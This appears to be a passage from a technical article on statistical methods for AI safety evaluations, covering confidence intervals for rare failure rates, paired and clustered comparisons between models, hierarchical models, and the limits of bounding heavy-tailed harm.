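If we treat the outputs as independent samples, Welch's t test gives p = 0.012, with B worse, while the Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.07, with A worse. With twice as many outputs from each model in the same proportions, both results would be significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.011), still in opposite directions. The Brunner-Munzel test gives almost the same result as the Mann-Whitney test because it measures the same quantity.

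A normality check would reject normality for both sets of scores, so the two-stage procedure would use the Mann-Whitney test. Its result would be the same whether B's ten worst outputs had a severity of 2 or 2,000.

The result can change again if the models answered the same prompts. If their harmful outputs all fell on different prompts, 30 differences would be nonzero. The signed-rank test would give B's ten large differences a rank total of 255 and A's twenty small ones a total of 210. That points slightly towards B as the worse model, but with p = 0.63. The paired t test would still give p = 0.012.

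The mean is the right quantity if the scores are proportional to harm, such as money lost, and the evaluator cares about the total harm a model would cause over many uses. B is then clearly the worse model. Ranks suit an evaluator who trusts only the order of the scores and wants to know which model's outputs tend to be worse. If any harmful output is unacceptable, comparing the failure rates directly (2% for A and 1% for B) is clearer than reporting θ, and also makes A look worse.

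An evaluator may not need an exact severity scale to choose between the models. B has half as many harmful outputs as A, so B does more total harm if each of its severe outputs is more than twice as harmful as each of A's mild ones. If the mild outputs are rude remarks and the severe ones are working instructions for a weapon, the evaluator can be confident that B is worse without knowing whether a severe output is 10 or 10,000 times as harmful as a mild one.

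## Intervals and tests for rare yes-or-no failures

For yes-or-no outcomes, the choice between a t test and a rank test hardly matters. The binomial distribution is a better starting point than either. It gives the exact probability of each number of failures if outcomes are independent and have the same failure rate.

### Why the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval for a failure rate, often called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate, p̂. It treats p̂ as normally distributed and uses p̂ in place of the true rate when estimating the variance. The second approximation causes the worst trouble when failures are rare, because a sample with no failures has an estimated variance of zero. The interval then runs from 0 to 0, even though the true failure rate may be above zero.

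With 500 prompts and a true failure rate of 0.2%, about 37% of evaluations have no failures, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them. It also misses when there are six or more failures, but that is very unlikely. Its coverage is therefore about 63% instead of 95%.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated the coverage of this interval for samples of about 600. Coverage was 93.1% at a true rate of 1%, 45.2% at 0.1% and 5.8% at 0.01%. Nearly all the loss of coverage at the two lower rates comes from samples with no failures.

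### Three better intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly to find the failure rates reasonably compatible with the observed count k. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that such an upper limit is valid. The limit falls below the true rate only if the observed count is so low that the true rate would produce it, or a lower one, less than 2.5% of the time. The same argument works for the lower limit, so coverage is at least 95% for any true rate and sample size.

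The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but not the estimated variance. It contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval. The interval has a positive width even when p̂ is zero, because the variance now depends on the candidate rate p. After no failures, the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

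The third interval is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If the failure rate is p, the probability of k failures in n prompts is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and multiplying this by the constant prior gives a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution.

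The table gives 95% intervals, in percent, for three results on 500 prompts. The last column shows each method's coverage when the true rate is 0.2%.

| Method | No failures | 1 failure (model A) | 7 failures (model B) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −0.19 to 0.59 | 0.37 to 2.43 | 63% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.74 | 0.005 to 1.11 | 0.56 to 2.86 | 98% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.76 | 0.04 to 1.12 | 0.68 to 2.86 | 92% |
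| Beta posterior | 0.005 to 0.73 | 0.05 to 1.11 | 0.69 to 2.86 | 92% |

The last three methods give nearly the same upper limits, which usually matter most for safety, but their lower limits differ more. Coverage for the Wilson interval drops to about 84% when the true rate is just under 0.035%, because a single failure then puts the whole interval above the true rate, making the model look worse than it is.

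The beta interval has a similar flaw. When a test finds no failures, the interval starts at 0.005%, so it would almost always exclude the true rate of a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts. An evaluator who only needs an upper limit can avoid this by using the 95th percentile as that limit and leaving the lower end at zero.

### When there are no failures

The one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson limit gives a simple rule for clean results. If a model passes all n prompts, the 95% upper limit is the rate p at which such a clean run would have a probability of 5%:

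(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces discussion of such bounds to medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

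If a model has no failures in 500 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.6%. Three earlier Claude models had perfect scores on child safety requests. Those scores would put the upper limit for each model at about 0.3% if each score came from 1,000 independent requests, and at about 0.03% if each came from 10,000.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. A model whose true rate is half that limit, 1 in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. Allowing one failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 prompts. The evaluator has to choose how many failures to allow before testing, because adding prompts only after a failure gives the model a second chance to pass and weakens the guarantee.

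Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change an evaluator's beliefs. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful prompts, and an evaluator who starts out thinking two failure rates are equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure should lower the probability of the higher rate to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability should fall only to about 44%. A benchmark that is large enough to test for a common type of harm can therefore be almost useless for a rare one.

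*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output. The limit therefore can't show that a model sometimes produces harmful output if none appears in the sample.

### What the simulations tested

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred questions. For each experiment, they drew 100 true success rates and simulated 200 evaluations for each combination of rate and size (3, 10, 30 or 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each interval contained the true value.

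For a single model and independent questions, the 95% CLT interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and it did worse with fewer. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, also covered the true rate too rarely. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

They also simulated three more complicated designs:

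- **Clustered questions.** Questions came in groups with similar difficulty. Neither the ordinary CLT interval nor the adjusted version that Miller recommends had the right coverage in small samples. A Bayesian model that included the groups did.
- **Independent comparisons.** CLT intervals for the difference between two models were too narrow in small samples. Intervals for the odds ratio based on Fisher's exact test were too wide, and Bayesian intervals for both quantities did well.
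- **Paired comparisons.** When both models answered the same questions, all the non-Bayesian methods they tried had coverage well below the target in small samples.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for one model, and Bayesian intervals for comparisons. They avoid naming a sample size at which the CLT becomes safe to use.

The simulations are good evidence against CLT intervals in small samples, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian ones. In the main experiments, the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. A 95% Bayesian interval has exactly 95% coverage on average when the true rates come from its prior, so its success there was guaranteed, apart from computational error.

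Rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are also a poor match for rare safety failures. Only about 1 in 500 of those rates would be below 0.2%, so most experiments, with 100 rates each, would have included none that low.

In a fairer test in an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, including ones centred on about 17% and about 83%, but kept the uniform prior for the analysis. The Bayesian intervals for a single model became too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank quickly with more data. They also tried fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. Even a 95% success rate means a failure rate of 5%, which is 25 times the 0.2% in the running example. Their title could therefore mislead a safety evaluator who has 2,000 prompts and expects two failures, because that sample is well beyond "a few hundred" but the normal approximation is still poor.

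In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more methods on samples of up to about 100, with pass rates between 2% and 98%, and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single model. For paired yes-or-no scores, the best choice was the Bonett-Price interval, a simple non-Bayesian formula that Bowyer and colleagues had not included. It had better worst-case coverage than their paired Bayesian method, which got worse beyond about 125 questions. No bootstrap interval for paired yes-or-no data reached its intended coverage, even with 100 questions.

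McGrath and Burke did study very rare events, with rates down to one in a million. They judge an interval by its coverage and also by its relative margin of error, which is half the interval's width divided by the true rate. A margin of 0.1 percentage points is small for a rate of 10% and useless for a rate of 0.01%. They recommend a relative margin of at most 0.5. For the Wald interval, the sample size needed for a relative margin ε at an expected rate p is

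n = 1.96²(1 − p)/(ε²p)

With ε = 0.5, this gives about 15 expected failures, whatever the rate. At a rate of 0.2%, that takes about 7,700 prompts. McGrath and Burke found that all four common intervals performed similarly once samples were this large, although the Wilson interval needed the least data to keep its coverage close to the target.

This criterion suits an evaluator who wants to estimate a failure rate, but it is too strict for one who only needs to show that the rate is below some limit. For example, 30,000 prompts without a failure can support a limit of 1 in 10,000 without giving a precise estimate of the rate.

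### Comparing models A and B

In the running example, model A fails on 1 of 500 prompts and model B on 7. If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, the evaluator could use Fisher's exact test. The test fixes the total at eight failures and calculates how likely each split between the models would be if their failure rates were equal. The probability that A would have no failures is about 0.0038, and the probability of exactly one is about 0.0308. Adding these and doubling the sum for a two-sided test gives p = 0.069, compared with 0.033 from the t test on the same data.

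Other exact tests let the total number of failures vary. They calculate the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one for every possible shared failure rate, and the largest of these probabilities is the p-value. Barnard's test gives about 0.035 if results are ranked by the usual z statistic. Boschloo's test, which ranks them by Fisher's p-value, gives about 0.06. That maximum occurs at shared failure rates near 50%, which the data clearly rule out. At 0.8%, the overall failure rate in the data, the calculation for Boschloo's test gives about 0.04.

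An interval for the difference avoids some of this argument over the threshold. Newcombe's hybrid method combines the two models' Wilson limits and gives an interval of 0.03 to 2.7 percentage points for B's excess failure rate. The unpaired Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues describe gives a probability of about 98% that B's true failure rate is higher. All these results suggest that B is the worse model, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

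The models answered the same prompts, so a paired test is the right choice. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which exactly one model failed. If the models are equally safe, that model is equally likely to be A or B.

If B also failed on the prompt that A failed, then B alone failed on six prompts and A alone failed on none. The exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. If A failed on a different prompt, then B alone failed on seven and A alone on one. The p-value is then 2 × (1 + 8)/2⁸, or 0.070.

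The Bonett-Price interval for B's excess failure rate runs from 0.10 to 2.29 points in the first case and from −0.04 to 2.43 in the second. These intervals are nearly the same, although one p-value is below 0.05 and the other isn't. An evaluator who reports only "significant" or "not significant" would reach different conclusions in the two cases because of one prompt.

The choice between exact and approximate tests usually matters less in larger evaluations, but it can still affect close results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two language models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 shared questions. The approximate McNemar test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

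Kotawala also found that, across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, an unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Safety evaluators can expect a smaller benefit when failures are rare, because pairing helps to the extent that two models fail on the same prompts. A and B share at most one failure, and if they share none, pairing gains almost nothing.

### Related prompts and repeated answers

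All the exact methods above assume independent outcomes. Safety prompts often violate this assumption because evaluators write a few templates and fill each with different details, or reword the same request many times. A model vulnerable to one version is then likely to be vulnerable to the others.

The *design effect* measures how much this inflates the variance of a failure rate. For clusters of m prompts with a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same cluster, it is

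design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 500 prompts come from 50 templates with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.28. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52, so the 500 prompts contain about as much information as 142 independent ones. A rough correction is to calculate the Wilson interval for 142 prompts with the same failure rate. Model B's interval then widens from 0.68–2.86% to about 0.4–5.0%.

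This correlation is realistic. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clusters on three benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. This implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

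Ignoring clusters can reduce an interval's coverage more than non-normality does. If B's true failure rate is 1.4% and the prompts are independent, the Wald interval covers that rate about 91% of the time. With a design effect of 3.52, an interval that ignores the clusters would cover it only about 70% of the time, even if the observed rate were normally distributed. With the ratio Miller found on DROP, coverage would be about 48%. A normality check on the scores can't detect this problem because it doesn't take into account which prompts belong together.

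Grouped questions can also make it harder to detect differences between models. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When the questions were treated as independent, the benchmark was too small to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size for four of the pairs. Accounting for the grouping by subject raised this to six.

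Exact tests don't protect against correlation between prompts from the same template. If the six prompts that only B failed all came from one template, McNemar's test would still give p = 0.031. If the evaluator counted templates instead of prompts, the models would differ on only one, and the p-value would be 1. The rule of three has the same weakness. If 30,000 prompts from 3,000 templates produced no failures, the upper limit could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, depending on how strongly the outcomes within a template are correlated.

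Repeated answers to the same prompt are also a form of clustering. Miller warns against calculating a standard error as if K answers to each of n prompts were K × n independent results. With K answers per prompt, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + average variance within prompts/K)/n

Only the second part shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five-ninths, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. Ten answers to each of 50 questions would then give about the same precision as one answer to each of 125 questions, not 500.

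How much it helps to repeat prompts when measuring rare failures depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If a model has a 0.2% chance of failing on each prompt, ten answers to one prompt are as useful for estimating the failure rate as one answer to each of ten prompts. If it always fails on one prompt in 500 and never on the rest, repeated answers to the same prompt add no information. The evaluator can tell these cases apart only by checking which prompts the failures came from.

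Some safety researchers already allow for clusters. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for safety rates on five sets of 500 to 1,400 dialogues each. For the average over all five, it uses a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of dialogues about the same harmful behaviour. This is sensible when there are plenty of failures, but if there were none, every resample would also have none, and the interval would have zero width, as a Wald interval would.

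Exact methods also don't remove bias from grading errors. Arawjo found that tests on raw scores from judge models can produce many false positives, and recommends using a random sample of human labels to correct the scores. This correction is difficult when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 100 outputs has only about an 18% chance of containing a failure.

### Hierarchical models

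A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, handles clusters by estimating how much failure rates vary between them. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, propose such models for AI evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software fits them to evaluation logs. A simple version for safety failures, with j standing for a template or type of harm, would be

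failuresⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The first line treats the outcomes within a group as binomial. The second lets failure rates differ between groups, on a logarithmic scale that keeps them between 0 and 1. The model pulls each group's estimate towards the overall rate, strongly if σ is small, meaning the groups are similar, and only slightly if σ is large. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it helps when some groups have only a few prompts.

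Luettgau and colleagues offer their approach as an alternative to t tests, which they say assume approximately normal data. For large samples, this again confuses normal scores with normal means, but their approach is sound for yes-or-no outcomes. They choose a binomial model because of the type of outcome, so they don't need a normality check.

Luettgau and colleagues' first example is less convincing evidence that ordinary methods understate uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and the hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Going 1.96 ordinary standard errors either side of the estimates gives almost the same intervals, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. They say the standard errors were much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals and could lead to overconfidence,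 but a standard error should be narrower than a 95% interval.

The model did change the overall estimate. A simple average over all the items is about 78%, because most of them were reasoning items, while the model's estimate is about 66%, midway between the two domains. Neither figure is wrong, but they estimate different quantities, so an evaluator should decide whether to weight each prompt or each type of task equally.

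Priors need particular care when failures are rare. The priors in that example centre the overall success rate on 50%, which is reasonable for a capability benchmark. If an evaluator used them unchanged for model A's single failure in 500 prompts, they would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.2% to roughly 0.6%. Luettgau and colleagues advise users to base priors on earlier results and to check what data those priors predict, which would reveal the mismatch. The second line of the model also assumes normality, in how the groups differ. An AI model that fails on one unusual template and almost never elsewhere may not fit that assumption well, and seven failures are too few to check this.

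It is also risky to treat two models' performance as equivalent whenever one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, as they propose. Suppose a third model passes all 20 of its prompts. With a uniform prior, the narrowest 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to about 13%. Model B's interval lies entirely inside that range, but 20 prompts are far too few to show that the two models are equally safe.

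### The cost of exact methods

Critics say exact methods are too cautious. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot-control models, uses Wilson intervals instead of Clopper-Pearson because they are narrower and still work well when rates are near 0 or 1. Bowyer and colleagues reject Clopper-Pearson for the same reason.

Clopper-Pearson needs only modestly more data for a single failure rate. McGrath and Burke calculate that it needs about 40% more than the other intervals to reach a relative margin of 0.4. That figure matches a calculation using only the upper half of the interval, which is longer than the lower half. In their tables of average width, Clopper-Pearson needs only about 12% more data than the Wald interval to reach a similar margin. After no failures in 500 prompts, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.74%, slightly lower than Wilson's 0.76%. The objection therefore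 has little force when a safety test finds no failures.

The objection that exact methods are too conservative is stronger for comparisons between models. If two models both have a true failure rate of 0.2% and each answers its own 500 prompts, Fisher's test gives a false positive in about 0.04% of comparisons, well below its 5% limit. With five or fewer failures in total, it can't give a significant result, however the failures are divided between the models. If the true rates are 0.2% and 1.4%, Fisher's test detects the difference about 44% of the time and the t test about 60%.

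A common compromise is the mid-p version of an exact test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For McNemar's test in the running example, it gives a p-value of 0.016 if the models share a failure and 0.039 if they don't. The mid-p version has more power but no strict guarantee on false positives. Arawjo recommends it for paired yes-or-no scores after finding that its error rate stayed acceptable in simulations, but those simulations did not include failure rates below 2%.

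A cautious method demands more evidence of safety when an evaluator wants to show that a failure rate is below a threshold. But when the question is whether an update has made a model worse, a cautious test is more likely to miss a real increase in failures, so an upper limit on the increase is more useful. If A were the old version and B the new one, the paired intervals would include increases of up to about 2.3 or 2.4 percentage points, more than ten times A's observed failure rate.

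## Bounds for severity when tails are heavy

Exact binomial methods count every failure equally, regardless of severity. To measure how much harm a model does, an evaluator has to estimate a mean loss or a high quantile instead. A single extreme output can then matter more than all the others combined.

### The tail index

In the strict sense, a loss X has a heavy tail if large values become rarer only as a power of their size:

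P(X > x) ≈ C/x^α for large x

The exponent α is the *tail index*. A loss twice as large is 2^α times as rare, so a smaller index means a heavier tail.

For a loss that cannot be negative, the mean is the area under the curve P(X > x) from zero to infinity. If the tail of that curve falls like 1/x^α, where α is the tail index, the area is finite only if α is above 1. The mean of the squared loss is the area under 2x·P(X > x), so it and the variance are finite only if α is above 2. The t3 distribution in the earlier simulations has an index of 3 and therefore a finite variance, while the Cauchy distribution has an index of 1 and no finite mean or variance.

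The table assumes a loss that follows the power law exactly from its smallest value upwards.

| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Share of the total from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | finite | 5% |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | 22% |
| 1.2 | finite | infinite | 46% |
| 0.74 | infinite | infinite | approaches 100% as the sample grows |

With a tail index of 1.5, the sample mean still converges, but its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, not the square root. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as much data instead of the usual 100. With an index of 0.74, the sample mean does not converge, and ten times as much data typically makes it about 2.2 times as large.

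### Evidence on AI harms

No study covered here estimates a tail index for losses caused by AI systems. The nearest evidence comes from severity ratings, cyber insurance claims and failure rates on individual prompts.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the factual errors of 21 open-weight models on 10,000 questions, using a scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. "Heavy-tailed" in the paper's title means only that severe errors were more common than an exponential curve would predict. A scale with eight positive values can't show that a distribution is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any model.

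The ratings still separated models with the same error rate. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, but in the upper part of the scale, one extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times as rare for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 times as rare for Ministral-14B.

Whether such ratings imply a heavy tail in actual harm depends on how much more harm each extra point represents, which can't be determined from the ratings. If each point meant ten times as much harm as the one below, and the pattern continued past the top of the scale, the tail index would be about 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which implies an infinite mean, and about 1.1 for Ministral-14B. If each point meant only twice as much harm, the indexes would be about 2.2 and 3.7, and both variances would be finite.

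Records of real incidents have the same limitation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates severity from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and 10 were rated 5. The paper treats the ratings as ordered labels, so we can't tell from the counts whether the worst incidents cost ten times or ten thousand times as much as the mildest.

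Cyber insurance has data that don't rely on a rating scale. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 150 events from claims made between 2020 and 2024, each with at least two victims. It uses a weighted count of victims as a proxy for economic loss. A power law with a tail index of 0.74 was a plausible fit. Events ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds about 1.8 times as much to total losses as the step below it. If this pattern continued at every larger size, the mean would be infinite.

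The tail can't continue forever, because the number of organisations is finite, so the mean depends mostly on where the tail stops. Five years of claims don't show where that is. Henderson and colleagues also couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean and variance, or a power law that falls off faster at large sizes. These were cyber incidents in general, not harms caused by AI.

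Insurance researchers suspect that AI losses will also have a heavy tail. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) observe that the worst incidents have grown from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. They also note that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause many losses at once. This is a good reason to plan for a heavy tail, but it isn't a measurement of one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses known losses from software and cyber incidents to check that its severity scale is wide enough, but does not infer claim rates for AI agents from them.

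Failure rates on individual prompts cannot exceed 1, but they can still vary extremely from prompt to prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that the model Phi-4 had an estimated 9.3 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 19%. That rewording adds as much to the average failure rate as about 200,000 prompts like the original.

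The lower end of the distribution of failure rates across prompts matters too. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies repeated attempts at a set of problems, and the same mathematics applies to repeated attempts to make a model fail. On any one prompt, the chance of seeing no failure in k tries shrinks exponentially with k. But if enough prompts have a failure rate p close to zero, with a density proportional to p^(b−1) there, the share of prompts with no failure after k tries shrinks only like 1/k^b. With b = 0.3, ten times as many tries would only halve the number of prompts with no observed failure.

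### What no sample can rule out

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 1,000 outputs each and records each output's loss in dollars. Model C's losses average $1. Model D is identical except that one output in 10,000 causes a loss of $100 million, which raises its mean loss to about $10,001.

The chance that D's sample contains no such loss is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. In those samples, D's data are exactly what C would produce, so the normality check's W, the rank test's p-value and every interval are the same. This holds for any sample size n, since a loss that occurs once in 10n outputs is absent from about 90% of samples. The size of the loss doesn't affect this probability. If the rare loss were $100 billion, D's mean would be about $10 million, and the evaluator would be no more likely to notice.

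*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves this formally. If a method gave an upper limit for the mean with 95% coverage for every distribution with a finite mean, that limit would have to be at least $10,001 in 95% of D's samples. Because D's samples usually look like C's, the limit would also have to be that high in at least 94% of C's samples, although C's true mean is $1. Making the loss in D rarer and larger raises the required limit without bound, so any upper limit with guaranteed 95% coverage must be infinite at least 95% of the time.

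The same argument applies to tests. If a test of a particular mean has a Type I error rate of at most 5% for every such distribution, its power is also at most 5%. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) gives three conditions for this result: every permitted distribution has a finite mean, every possible mean belongs to at least one permitted distribution, and every mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. The result still holds if evaluators decide during sampling when to stop, provided they eventually stop.

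Requiring a finite variance doesn't help, because D's variance is finite. This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which implies that for each distribution with a finite variance, the usual interval's coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. But the sample size needed to get close depends on the distribution, and any given size is far too small for some distribution.

An evaluator can still put a lower limit on the mean loss when losses can't be negative, by capping every loss at, say, $1,000. The capped losses lie between $0 and $1,000, and their mean can't exceed the true mean, so a valid lower limit on the capped mean is also valid for the true mean. A sample can therefore show that a model's mean loss is high, but showing that it is low requires further assumptions.

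Rank tests don't escape the problem by being less sensitive to extremes, because they compare order rather than means.

### Scores with a known ceiling

The simplest solution is to use scores with a fixed maximum. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a loss that occurs once in 10n outputs can change the mean by at most 1/(10n). A 1-to-5 scale can be converted to this range by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.

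A ceiling doesn't make the t test safe, as the zero-width interval after a clean run showed. It does make other intervals possible. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval that uses only the range of the scores:

x̄ ± √(ln(40)/(2n))

With 1,000 outputs the margin is 0.043, whatever the scores are. It is this wide because it allows for the largest possible variance.

An empirical Bernstein interval uses the sample variance V instead, and adds a term in case the sample has understated the true variance:

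x̄ ± [√(2V·ln(80)/n) + 7·ln(80)/(3(n − 1))]

If 10 of 1,000 outputs get the maximum score of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.010. The first term is about 0.009 and the second about 0.010, so the margin is about 0.020. The second term, which allows for extreme scores that the sample missed, makes up more than half of the margin.

Betting-based intervals start from an imaginary gamble. For each candidate mean m, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each score in turn, so that the final wealth is the product of the factors

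1 + λ(xᵢ − m)

The gambler can change the stake λ from one score to the next, but must set it before seeing the score and cannot go into debt. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator rules out every m for which the wealth is at least 20 when sampling stops, and the remaining values form a 95% interval.

The table compares the methods on this sample, with negative lower limits set to zero. The first betting interval spreads its stakes over all possible failure rates. The second uses stakes tuned in advance for a sample of exactly 1,000.

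| Method | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.053 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 0.030 |
| Betting, valid whenever sampling stops | 0.002 to 0.026 |
| Betting, tuned to 1,000 outputs | 0.004 to 0.021 |
| Exact binomial | 0.005 to 0.018 |

The exact binomial interval is the narrowest because it relies on every score being 0 or 1. Its upper limit is also useful for graded scores. Since no score exceeds 1, the mean can't be larger than the share of outputs that score above zero, so an upper limit for that share is also an upper limit for the mean. After 1,000 scores of zero, this gives a one-sided limit of about 0.003, while the empirical Bernstein margin is about 0.010.

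All these intervals require the evaluator to know the ceiling beforehand, and a higher ceiling makes them wider. If losses can reach $1 million, Hoeffding's margin with 1,000 outputs is $43,000, even if every observed loss was under $10. Using the largest observed loss as the ceiling would bring back the original problem, since Model D's largest observed loss is usually no higher than C's. An artificial cap changes the estimand to the mean of the capped losses, which leaves out the part of a catastrophe above the cap.

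### Thresholds and quantiles

An evaluator can estimate how often losses exceed a chosen threshold instead of estimating the mean. Each loss either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, so exact binomial methods apply however heavy the tail is. If none of 1,000 outputs causes a loss above $1 million, the 95% upper limit for the rate of such losses is about 0.3%.

The result doesn't limit how far above $1 million a loss might go, and using more thresholds doesn't solve this. The mean is the area under the exceedance curve, and with 1,000 outputs the upper limit for that curve never falls below about 0.3%, however high the threshold. The area under that limit is infinite, so it gives no finite upper bound on the mean, which is Bahadur and Savage's result.

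A quantile bound instead fixes a share of outputs and puts an upper limit on the loss at that quantile. If n outputs are independent, the chance that all of their losses fall below the 99th percentile is at most 0.99ⁿ (exactly that for continuous losses). With 299 outputs, this chance is just under 5%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the largest observed loss is at or above the 99th percentile. The 99.9th percentile requires 2,995 outputs. To avoid relying on the single largest loss, an evaluator can use the second largest, which requires 473 outputs for the 99th percentile.

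These bounds hold without a finite mean or variance, but they do not measure harm beyond the quantile, which can be most of the total. With a tail index of 1.2, the worst 1% of outputs cause 46% of all losses. The bounds can also be uninformative on a short scale. If two models each have a single 5 among 299 answers on the 1-to-5 scale, the upper bound for both is 5, the scale's maximum.

### Assuming a limit on the variance

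A limit on the variance allows losses of any size if the largest are rare enough. If the standard deviation is at most σ, a loss that occurs once in 10n outputs can't be much larger than σ√(10n). It can therefore move the mean by only about 0.32σ/√n, which is well within an ordinary margin of error.

The median of means is one method that uses this assumption. The evaluator divides the outputs at random into k equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group average has at least a 75% chance of lying within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean. The median can be further away only if at least half of the group averages are. With nine groups, the chance of that is less than 5%, which gives a 95% margin of 6σ/√n.

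This is worse than applying Chebyshev's inequality directly to the ordinary mean, which gives about 4.5σ/√n. The median of means gives a smaller margin only at higher confidence levels. At 99.99% confidence and with more groups, its margin is about 17σ/√n, compared with 100σ/√n for the ordinary mean.

The median of group averages also handles rare failures poorly. If only one of 1,000 sampled outputs is harmful, eight of the nine group averages are zero, and so is their median. The margin is still valid, but the estimate ignores the only harmful output.

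The larger difficulty is finding a value for σ. Chen notes that the 1956 argument also rules out a general upper limit for the variance, so the evaluator can't take σ from the data and claim the same guarantee. The value has to come from outside the data, for example a contract that caps liability or a limit on how much money an AI agent can spend.

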